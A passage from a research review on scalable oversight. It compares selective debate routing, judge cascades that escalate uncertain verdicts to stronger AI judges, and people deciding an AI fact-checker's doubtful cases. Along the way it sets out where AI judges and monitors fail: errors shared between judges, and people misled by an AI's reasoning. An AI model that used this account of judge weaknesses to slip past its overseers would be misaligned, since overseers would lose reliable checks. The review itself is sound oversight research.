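Fan and colleagues reject raw confidence as a trigger for two reasons. Choosing a threshold requires labelled cases from the task, which a new task may not have. And when they compared the confidence of right and wrong answers, most scores were near the top of the scale, and wrong answers sometimes scored higher than right ones. Even hesitant or shallow reasoning often received a high score.

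In a single call, the iMAD system makes the model justify its answer, argue against it, and then give a final answer with a confidence for each side. A program then extracts 41 features from the question and the response, including length, readability, counts of nouns and verbs, the type of question, and words that express doubt or contrast. A small neural network uses these features and the stated confidence to compute a score p between 0 and 1. If p is below 0.7, iMAD holds a debate.

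Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that they left out of the tests, one about biomedical research and one about images. They labelled each example by whether the model's first answer was right. The main term of the training loss is

−(1 − p)² log p for a right answer, and −2p² log(1 − p) for a wrong one.

A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 adds 3.7 to the loss, twice as much as a right answer with a score of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the network hardest to lower its scores for wrong answers that look right. Two other terms penalise poorly calibrated scores and scores that conflict with signs of hesitation in the text.

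Fan and colleagues want the network to find errors that debate can correct, but the labels record only whether the first answer was right, not how debate affected it. The network can therefore learn which answers are probably wrong, but it has no direct way to learn which of them debate would fix.

They tested the system with Gemini 2.0 Flash on medical exam questions (MedQA), general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), questions about images (OKVQA and VQA-v2), and school science (ScienceQA). The flips in the table are percentages of all questions. "7.1 of 11.9" means that full debate would have corrected 11.9% of answers and selective debate corrected 7.1%.

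| Test | Alone | Full debate | Selective | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Tokens saved against full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 7.1 of 11.9 | 1.7 of 6.6 | 68% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 3.4 of 6.9 | 1.1 of 4.2 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 16.2 of 19.1 | 2.7 of 14.0 | 70% |
| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 2.6 of 4.9 | 0.6 of 3.4 | 67% |
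| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 4.3 of 9.2 | 0.4 of 5.7 | 60% |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 5.7 of 7.9 | 0.9 of 4.5 | 57% |

The paper's headline figures have different baselines. Its method used 92% fewer tokens than a much larger procedure in which five models debate in groups, and it was 13.5 points more accurate on GSM8K than a single answer.

That gain is somewhat suspect, because Gemini 2.0 Flash alone got only 71.3% of these school problems right, while the much smaller models that Hu and colleagues tested got 81% and 91% on a sample from the same set. Many of its first answers may have been wrong for some reason other than weak arithmetic, perhaps the prompt or the limit on length, and debate could easily fix such errors. On the other five tests, selective debate scored from 0.3 points below full debate to 1.4 points above it. Its main benefit there was that it used only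 about a third to two-fifths as many tokens as full debate.

Fan and colleagues also ran the scheme from *Debate Only When Necessary* with a fixed threshold of 0.8. It did worse than full debate on all six tests and, excluding arithmetic, trailed iMAD by 0.9 to 3.8 points. This shows that a threshold borrowed from other tasks and models can do badly, but not how well one fitted to each task would have done.

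### Disagreement among three votes

Hu and colleagues asked how much routing could gain at best, and how much of that gain could be captured using a signal that takes little compute. Their main test uses 300 questions from MuSiQue, each of which requires combining two to four facts from a set of passages. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, answered using three procedures: a single answer, a majority vote of three answers, and a debate of seven model calls. Each procedure could generate up to 960 tokens per question. Debates typically used more than 400 and votes fewer than 120, so any advantage of debate may come partly from generating more text.

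The three procedures got similar scores but were often right on different questions. Llama scored 39.7% with a single answer, 40.3% with voting and 43.7% with debate. An oracle router, which picks a procedure that gets the question right whenever there is one, would have scored 57.7%, 14.0 points more than debate. For Ministral, such a router would have scored 13.7 points more than voting, its best procedure.

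Because the votes and debates used random sampling, part of this gap is luck that no router could exploit. For example, if two procedures each have an independent 50% chance of getting a question right, at least one of them will be right 75% of the time. The oracle would therefore score 75%, but nothing measured beforehand could predict which procedure to pick.

Hu and colleagues' router uses the answer chosen by three votes by default and calls a debate only when all three votes differ. The table shows how debate changed Llama's voted answers. The counts of correct votes are calculated from rounded percentages.

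| Llama's three votes | Questions | Right by vote | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| Two to one | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| All differ | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 | +14 |
| Total | 300 | 121 | 47 | 37 | +10 |

Voting alone got 121 questions right, and debating every question got 131. The router, which debated only the 74 questions where the vote split three ways, got 135 right, or 45.0%. It therefore beat full debate by four questions, or 1.3 points. Always choosing correctly between voting and debate would have got 168 right, 37 more than full debate, so the router achieved 11% of the possible improvement. With Ministral, the router got 152 right, against 147 for voting and 141 for full debate. This was a gain of 1.7 points over voting, or 19% of the possible improvement.

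Neither gain is statistically significant. The 95% intervals run from −3.7 to +5.3 points for Llama and from −1.7 to +4.0 for Ministral. Combining the two models gives an estimated gain of 1.6 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.125. Routers that also learned from the length of the question and the passages did no better, probably because 300 questions were too few to train them.

The router also uses far more computation than a single answer because the model rereads long passages on every call. Hu and colleagues estimate that 10,000 questions a day with Llama would cost $4.42 with single answers, $16.19 with the router and $31.94 with debate every time.

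### Safe cases and useful cases

Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is unlikely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, but not where it will correct a wrong answer. In Llama's three-way splits, debate changed 3% of answers from right to wrong, compared with 14% and 17% in the other two groups. But debate corrected wrong answers in all three groups, so a router that sends only three-way splits to debate misses most of these corrections.

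Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that 66% of the cases debate helped had unanimous wrong votes, but their table shows that only 17 of the 47 helpful flips (36%) followed such a vote. The 66% figure counts all 31 helpful flips outside the three-way splits, including 14 that followed two-to-one votes. For Ministral, 13 of 27 helpful flips fell outside the three-way splits, and just five followed a unanimous vote.

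The claim about safety also needs qualifying, because few first answers in three-way splits were right. Llama was right in only 12 of its 74 three-way splits, and debate made two of those answers (17%) wrong. It did the same to 27% of the right unanimous answers and 40% of the right two-to-one answers. Debate corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers in every group. When the correction rate is similar across groups, the gain formula for flips gives the largest gain where the fewest first answers are right.

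Ministral's results fit this explanation better than the idea that disagreement makes debate safe. When its votes split three ways, debate turned nine of about 17 right answers wrong but corrected 14 of about 76 wrong ones, for a net gain. Debate turned a right answer wrong on 9.7% of all questions with three-way splits, slightly more than the 8.2% of all questions with unanimous votes.

Debate can lower accuracy more when the disagreeing judges start out more accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) describes a panel of three judges that all used the small model Qwen3-4B. Discussion stopped immediately if all three agreed, so it could change the verdict only when they disagreed. In 35 to 40% of those disagreements, wrong arguments swayed a judge that had been right. Accuracy fell from 87.8% for one judge to 87.0% for the panel.

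Hu and colleagues argue that no rule based on disagreement could separate helpful from harmful cases among the rest, however many questions it learned from. Their argument holds for three votes, which can only split in three ways. A model that gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time will give it three times in a row about a third of the time, but ten votes would usually reveal its uncertainty.

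Hu and colleagues tried to find the mistakes behind unanimous votes by asking Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and to either keep or change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 right ones, so the test was useless for routing. They note that the wording of the prompt may have caused this. Fan and colleagues also make the model argue against itself, but their network uses features of the text, not just whether the model changes its answer.

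A scheme that uses disagreement between judges to decide which cases to debate has to measure that disagreement before any discussion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of seven judges were unanimous on only 25% of cases when they voted blind, and one round of debate removed nearly all the disagreement. Most of the reduction came from judges reconsidering their verdicts and seeing how the others had voted. Exchanging arguments added only 4.3 percentage points. Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the arguments persuaded the judges.

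### Why the three studies reach different conclusions

The three studies' results differ less than their descriptions suggest. Eo and colleagues and Fan and colleagues present selective debate as a success because it saves computation and usually beats a single answer. Hu and colleagues emphasise how far it falls short of an oracle. The table compares the studies on the same terms, with gains in percentage points. The last column compares selective debate with either never debating or always debating, whichever did better.

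| Study | Share of questions debated | Gain over never debating | Gain over the better fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eo and colleagues | 0.4–43% | −0.7 to +2.7 | −2.6 to +2.7 |
| Fan and colleagues | 4–22% | +2.0 to +13.5 | −0.3 to +8.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, MuSiQue | 25–31% | +1.7 to +4.7 | +1.3 to +1.7 |

Apart from the doubtful result on arithmetic, no study found a gain of more than three points over the better fixed policy. Applying Hu and colleagues' oracle standard to Fan and colleagues' results also makes the two studies' findings look more alike. A perfect router would have beaten full debate by 3.4 to 14 points on Fan and colleagues' six tests. Their system recovered 60% of that gap on arithmetic and 31% on school science, but no more than 15% on the other four tests, and on general knowledge it did slightly worse than full debate. Hu and colleagues' recoveries of 11% and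 19% are therefore not unusually poor.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the quality of the debates. Debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on school arithmetic by five points, but on a sample from the same set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting. If the debaters rarely correct anything, no signal can find many cases where debate helps. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), which tests debate on data cleaning, argues that debate helps only if the critic is more precise than the model it criticises. Across 100 tasks, debate did more harm where the first model was already accurate, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.25).

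The routers also differ in the shares of helpful and harmful flips they keep. Averaged over the six tests, Fan and colleagues' system kept about two-thirds of the helpful flips and a fifth of the harmful ones. Hu and colleagues' rule kept a third of Llama's helpful flips and a twentieth of its harmful ones. The features of the text may contain more information than three votes, but these figures can't establish that because the systems used different models and debates.

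Some of the contrast also comes from differences in statistical caution. Hu and colleagues report intervals for their gains and call the gains inconclusive. The tables from Eo and colleagues and from Fan and colleagues include no intervals, and many of their differences would probably be inconclusive by the same standard.

### Assigned opponents and a separate judge

*From Argument Components to Graphs*, published in June 2026, reports the later test that most resembles a debate before a judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probability that one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or has neither relation to it. If no label's probability exceeded 0.70, the system randomly assigned the two most likely labels to two debaters using the same model, and each argued for its label. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the transcript.

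| Pairs of statements | Number debated | Helpful flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain pairs only | 332 | 84 | 48 |
| All pairs | 2,407 | 249 | 236 |
| Difference (confident pairs) | 2,075 | 165 | 188 |

Debate produced 36 more correct labels on the uncertain 14% of pairs. The difference between the first two rows suggests that it produced 23 fewer on the rest. Selective debate depends on this pattern, which appeared here with fixed sides and a separate judge. Macro-F1, which gives each type of relation equal weight, was 0.562 without debate, 0.585 with selective debate and 0.561 with full debate.

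However, the judge was stronger than the debaters, whereas oversight protocols are meant for judges that are weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.578 on its own, so most of the improvement might have come from consulting a better model. The researchers also chose the threshold on the test data, and the result depends heavily on the measure. Raising the threshold to 0.75 sent 48% of pairs to debate and lowered macro-F1 to 0.571, but it raised weighted F1, which counts common relations more, from 0.672 to 0.680. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a weighted F1 of 0.684 by reasoning step by step without debate. Macro-F1 also depends strongly on the 42 pairs in which one statement attacks the other.

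*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a newer model as the judge. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, discussed whether a set of evidence supported a claim. On a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, the panel scored about two points lower than a single GPT-5 mini. When a learned rule sent only 5% of cases to the panel, the score was 0.6 points higher than the single model's, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.9. In a separate trial with 50 cases per dataset, routing used 24 to 45% fewer tokens, but the sample was too small to rule out a loss of accuracy.

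The panel and the single judge used different models, so comparing them can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of changing models. On another dataset, the panel scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-5 mini but 1.3 points lower than a reasoning model working alone.

No published experiment appears to combine a confidence threshold with a language-model judge weaker than its debaters. The judges in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* were weaker, but they saw a debate on every question, however confident they were. Elasky and colleagues also held a debate on every problem. Their results suggest two other ways to limit debate. One is to cut the rebuttals, since the judges did about as well after seeing only the proposed solution and one critique. The other is to test each pair of models in advance to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and the judge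 checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues caution that this test may not carry over to debates with assigned sides.

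## What happened when uncertain verdicts went to a stronger judge instead?

A judge cascade works like selective debate, except that the first judge's uncertain cases go to a stronger judge. The stronger judge usually decides without seeing the first verdict, and its answer is final.

The stronger judge is asked to find the right answer, whereas a debater may be assigned to argue for a false one. But a cascade doesn't help when the system under review is more capable than any judge the overseer trusts.

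*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes AI judges from amplified oversight, its term for methods such as debate. The judges are often weaker and cheaper than the systems they oversee and should ask for further guidance when they need it, while amplified oversight has to produce a reliable overall judgment by itself.

### JEV with GPT-6 behind it

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested a cascade with JEV as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the stronger one. JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and typically answered in 0.15 seconds, while GPT-6 cost about $12 and took 1.9 seconds. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, both judges picked the better answer 92.5% of the time. On the harder pairs of JudgeBench, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%.

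In the cascade, JEV judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders. Let p₁(A, B) be the probability it gave to A when A came first, and p₁(B, A) the probability it gave to B when B came first. Its combined probability for A was

p̄(A) = ½ [p₁(A, B) + 1 − p₁(B, A)],

and its confidence was the larger of p̄(A) and 1 − p̄(A). A judge that gives 90% to whichever answer comes first ends up with a confidence of 50%, so the cascade escalates verdicts that depend only on position.

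Li and colleagues fixed their rule for choosing the threshold before looking at any held-out results. The rule gave 0.9, the most permissive threshold that kept the cascade within two points of GPT-6 on 96 labelled pairs. They applied it unchanged to 1,610 other pairs. The cascade escalated 31% of them, including 85% of the pairs JEV got wrong. It scored 93.4%, 0.9 points higher than GPT-6 alone (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7), at 41% of GPT-6's fee. The cascade beat GPT-6 because JEV was confident and correct on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

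For a second test, the researchers chose two new workloads on which JEV was weak. One was PPE, which pairs right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. The other was a set of JudgeBench pairs written by a different model. Applying the more cautious lower-bound rule to 100 labelled pairs from each workload gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The researchers then ran the cascade live on another 570 pairs. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

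| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new pairs (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The 0.9-point gain in the first test depends on the mix of cases. RewardBench supplied 83% of the pairs in that test. In an earlier version of the study, it supplied fewer than half of the 510 held-out pairs, and the same cascade with the same threshold scored 0.6 points below GPT-6, at 57% of its fee.

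Faulty labels may also account for some of the gain. One of the researchers checked disputed items in a sample that included 400 RewardBench pairs, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 29 of those pairs, and the researcher agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on five. The check widened GPT-6's lead over JEV on the 400 pairs from 1.3 points to 3.0. A correction of that size could erase the cascade's 1.3-point lead on RewardBench.

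The original rule did not work with every fallback. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, it set the threshold at 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier RewardBench pairs had the most influence on the threshold.

Escalation also reduces the time saved by using a weaker judge first. In a live run that escalated 47% of pairs, the typical pair took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for GPT-6 alone. In the test that escalated 74%, the typical pair took 1.87 seconds, compared with 1.91 for GPT-6 alone.

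Li and colleagues received API credits from OpenAI, which makes GPT-6. Their acknowledgements do not mention TypeSafe, which sells JEV. They found six open models about as accurate as JEV, so the approach may not depend on one company's product, but they didn't test those models in a cascade.

### Where JEV's confidence stopped helping

JEV's confidence was a good guide to when GPT-6 was worth paying for. Both judges ruled on 4,850 cases from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, which tests whether an answer fits the evidence supplied. On the 3,744 cases where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, the two were almost equally accurate, at 94.7% for JEV and 94.4% for GPT-6. On the other 1,106, GPT-6 was more accurate, at 75.0% compared with 67.7% for JEV.

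JEV's confidence was less useful when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one, as its lower AUROC on these pairs suggests. When its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 7.9% of these pairs, compared with 1.5% of pairs where the right answer was more elaborate. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade scored one point below GPT-6's 90.1%. It needed a threshold of 0.99 to match GPT-6, which meant sending 76% of the pairs to GPT-6.

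Escalating from JEV to GPT-5.4 would have helped very little on prose without a reference text, because both judges were close to guessing. Li and colleagues asked them whether each of 200 general responses, half of which did, contained made-up claims. JEV was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). GPT-5.4 was right 56% of the time with an average confidence of 0.96.

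### A guaranteed level of agreement with people

Li and colleagues set their threshold by comparing the cascade with GPT-6. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compare it with human verdicts instead, and prove a guarantee. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and a tolerated chance that the guarantee fails, δ. The method looks for a threshold λ such that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

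P(the judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The method needs a calibration set of cases that people have already judged, usually 500 in these experiments. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how many of the verdicts above it disagree with the human majority. From that count, it computes an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, which is the highest rate that would produce so few disagreements with probability at least δ. If the bound is no higher than α, the threshold passes and the method tries a slightly lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

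Suppose α and δ are both 10% and a threshold accepts 100 calibration cases. The threshold passes with five disagreements but fails with six, even though 6% is well below 10%. A judge whose true disagreement rate was exactly 10% would produce six or fewer about 12% of the time, which is more than δ allows. Stopping at the first failure prevents the method from trying hundreds of thresholds and keeping one that passed by luck.

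Jung and colleagues extend this to a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They fit each judge's threshold on the calibration cases that the earlier judges weren't confident enough to decide, and allow each test a failure probability of δ/3, so the chance that at least one of the three tests fails is at most δ. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the cascade gives no verdict, whereas Li and colleagues always accept GPT-6's answer.

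The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor, but then the cascade accepts few verdicts. To get more verdicts accepted, the researchers show a judge a few examples of human preferences, ask it to predict the next one, and repeat this with up to five sets of examples. They use the average probability as the judge's confidence. On one set of chatbot answers, this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.46 to 0.63.

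The table shows how often the cascade reached its target over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases. The last column is for a simpler scheme that takes GPT-4's confidence at face value. When the target is 90%, for example, it accepts any verdict with a confidence of at least 90%.

| Task | Target agreement | Cascade's coverage | Splits in which the cascade met the target | Same, GPT-4 at face value |
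|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 42.0% |
| Chatbot conversations | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 0.1% |
| Mixed benchmark that allows ties | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 2.4% |

The cascade met its target in about 90% of splits, as promised, but left between a third and three-fifths of the cases undecided. Lower targets leave fewer undecided. On the chatbot conversations, with a target of 80% agreement with people, the cascade decided nearly 80% of cases. This is useful because GPT-4 agreed with people only 78% of the time when it had to judge every case. These judges are now obsolete, but the test works with any judge, and newer ones should decide more cases.

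The guarantee doesn't always save money. On the chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, the cascade with five sets of examples cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one set, it cost 34% less than GPT-4, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample of the cases the judge will face. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, though coverage at the 85% target was only 55%. A change of subject or a new kind of deception could do more damage.

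Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all accepted cases. A judge could agree with people 95% of the time on chat and 60% on mathematics and still meet a target of 85%. The standard for correctness is human opinion, so a judge that falls for the same bad argument as most people counts as correct.

Handing the undecided cases to people would not be a simple remedy, because people disagree more on those cases. Jung and colleagues collected several human verdicts on a sample of conversations and found that, on average, 90% of people sided with the majority on cases the cascade accepted, but only 82% did on cases it left undecided.

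In selective debate, the same test could limit errors among the direct answers the scheme accepts, but not among verdicts given after a debate.

### Escalating unfamiliar cases

A judge may be unsure because two answers are about equally good, or because the case is unlike its training data. A stronger judge is more likely to help with an unfamiliar case than with a near-tie. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, therefore send cases to the stronger judge based only on how unfamiliar they are.

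The cheaper judge is a reward model, which learns people's preferences from examples. Developers use reward models to score answers when training other models. This one compares two answers and outputs the strength of its preference and an uncertainty score, which rises with the pair's distance from the 6,766 pairs it trained on. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, decides the pair instead.

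| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Most uncertain pairs escalated | Same number escalated at random | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 42.5% escalated | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% escalated | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

RM-Bench contains subtle errors and misleading writing styles, and the reward model did so badly on it that, even with a good router, the combination of the reward model and DeepSeek-R1 scored six points below DeepSeek-R1 alone. On RewardBench's chat questions, however, the combination scored 98.3%, higher than the reward model (95.8%) or DeepSeek-R1 (95.5%) alone.

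Comparing the method with random escalation at equal numbers of escalations slightly overstates its advantage, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, escalating the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while escalating a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. The advantage was therefore 1.5 points at equal time, compared with about 2.5 at equal numbers of escalations. A comparison with random escalation also can't show whether unfamiliarity is a better signal than ordinary confidence.

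Xu and colleagues then used the combined judge to train a small Llama model. Escalating 18% of the comparisons raised the model's win rate on a test of difficult requests from 28.1% to 29.8%. Escalating a similar number at random raised it to 28.5%. Differences this small could be due to chance. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which made neither the Llama models nor DeepSeek-R1.

### Errors that both judges make

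A cascade can correct the cheap judge's mistake only if the stronger judge gets that case right. It can beat the stronger judge only where the cheap judge is right, the stronger one is wrong, and the cheap judge is confident enough for its verdict to stand. Its gain over the stronger judge is

(accepted cases only the cheap judge gets right − accepted cases only the stronger judge gets right) / all cases.

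A case that both judges get wrong stays wrong whatever the threshold. Suppose two judges each make 20 errors in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, the judges will share about four, and a perfect router could reach about 96% accuracy. If they share 16, even a perfect router can't exceed 84%.

On the original JudgeBench pairs, JEV made 75 errors in 350 cases and GPT-6 made 24. Both were wrong on 15 cases, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. GPT-6 was right on the other 60 cases JEV got wrong, so a cascade could be much more accurate than JEV alone. It could be only slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone, because JEV was right on only nine of the cases GPT-6 got wrong.

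In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch found far more overlap between JEV and three other inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts on criteria that people had already used to rate them. The 84 confident errors mentioned earlier were JEV's, 12 from each of seven sets of texts. The other three judges gave 252 verdicts on those cases, and 242 (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. The expected share was 50%, based on how often they gave that answer on other cases with the same criterion and human rating. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated JEV's wrong answer 95% of the time.

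These shared errors left a cascade with little to gain. Rao and Callison-Burch put JEV first and compared the result with the best single judge on each of nine sets. When they chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the largest average gain was 1.5 points, and the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six sets. Even when they chose thresholds with the answers already known, the largest gain was only 2.0 points. On seven of the nine sets, however, a cascade matched the best language-model judge at less than half the cost.

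The researchers repeated the test with Perplexity's Decider, which has the same kind of interface as JEV but comes from another company. The other judges repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. The researchers say they have no incentives from TypeSafe, Perplexity or those companies' competitors.

Some of these shared errors may be caused by wrong labels, because several judges that correctly disagree with a wrong label will all appear to make the same mistake. Of JEV's 72 confident errors on texts with more than one human rater, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked information about the conventions people used when rating. On one set of essays, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while JEV and the three language models each put at most about 4% there.

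Li and colleagues found a similar problem with labels. When JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1, it and GPT-6 were right or wrong together on all but two of 2,332 cases. A person checked 26 HaluEval answers that both judges had got wrong according to the labels, and the evidence did not support the label in 24 of them.

The two JEV studies are compatible because they used different fallbacks and different standards of success. Li and colleagues found that a cascade could usually keep a much stronger judge's accuracy for a lower fee. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a cascade could beat the best judge available, and it rarely did by much. For an overseer, a stronger judge is worth adding for the cases it gets right and the first judge gets wrong. A second judge with a different design or maker won't necessarily get many of those cases right.

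Debate might correct some errors that a stronger judge would also make, because one debater is assigned to argue for the right answer even if no model would have chosen it unprompted. That debater may still fail to find a good argument if it shares the judges' misconception.

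## Does selective routing work when people do the judging?

In a selective scheme, people can decide the cases an AI judge is unsure about, as GPT-6 did for JEV, or they can be the judges and, when unsure, see a debate or advice before deciding. In the first role, people have raised accuracy by a few points. There is less evidence on the second role, and it gives little reason to rely on a person's own confidence to decide when to show them a debate or advice.

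### Handing an AI's doubtful verdicts to people

Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested the first arrangement on their 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now obsolete, that they had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied, and then rated each claim and the sentence as a whole. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the right answer.

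The human raters were 475 online workers with no special skill in fact-checking. They could search the web but had no AI help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time. (The main text puts the majority vote at 80.6% and an appendix puts it at 84.7%, but both are below the AI's 87.7%.)

Even so, using the people's vote on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a significant improvement on the AI alone (p = .012). People found these sentences hard too, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI's confidence dropped. Routing also cut the number of human ratings from about 10,500 to about 1,500.

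Only the AI's confidence determined which sentences went to people. Raters reported how sure they were on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues left those reports out of their analysis. The study therefore can't show whether routing by the raters' confidence would work better or worse than routing by the AI's.

### What helped people on the routed cases

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the same 280 sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They recruited ten separate groups averaging 72 raters. One group worked unaided and the other nine saw different parts of the AI rater's output. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters, which is usually lower than that of a majority vote.

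| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed reports ("AI Debate") | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

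(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. One chart in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the breakdown by whether the AI was right.)

The study distinguishes over-reliance, where the help makes people less accurate on sentences the AI got wrong, from under-reliance, where people still give the wrong rating when the AI had the right one. Only the quotations, which Jain and colleagues call evidence, improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. A quotation can help even a reader who rejects the AI's conclusion or never learns it.

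Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments produced the largest gain when the AI was right and a loss of about 16 points when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on two-fifths of these sentences, the two effects mostly cancelled each other out. Showing the judgment with a confidence score but no reasoning also misled people when the AI was wrong (p = .042).

The same help could appear very effective on an unsorted workload. If the gains and losses stayed the same on sentences where the AI was right 95% of the time, showing people its reasoning and judgments would raise their accuracy by about 13 points. An overseer who plans to use a protocol only on doubtful cases should therefore test it on such cases.

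The debate condition comes close to selective debate with human judges, although the cases were chosen because the AI was unsure, not because the judge was. Debate caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. The difference from unaided raters was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about three. Jain and colleagues note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides and that the two reports contained twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, so raters may have ignored them. A debate with shorter speeches and replies might do better.

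The result for quotations is also less secure than its p-value of .023 suggests. It was the only one of nine comparisons with unaided raters to reach significance, and nine independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about one time in five.

Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still over-relied on them.

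### Practised raters needed less help

To test whether quotations improved the whole scheme, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings per sentence from 264 people who saw quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combination's accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unaided raters (p = .001). Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain some of the gain, because the unaided ratings came from the first experiment, while this follow-up was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds.

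A later round compared aided and unaided raters at the same stage. Unaided individuals got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, up from 67.3%, and the combination with their majority vote reached 90.3%. The combination reached 90.5% when raters had quotations, a negligible difference. Practice alone may therefore explain about half of the earlier two-point gain, though the later votes used fewer ratings per sentence, so the two rounds are not strictly comparable.

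The fullest help, which included the AI's reasoning, judgments and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004) and the accuracy of the combination to 88.9%. The combination was still more accurate than the AI alone, so the benefit of routing held up better than the benefit of any particular help when the raters' skill changed. The best threshold also hardly changed and was between 0.62 and 0.72 for every kind of help in this round. This suggests that an overseer may need to retest the help more often than the threshold.

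### People who judged debates themselves

In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, people replaced the language models as judges. The questions, AI advocates and order of steps were the same, but each participant judged only one question. The participants were online workers without expertise in these subjects, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

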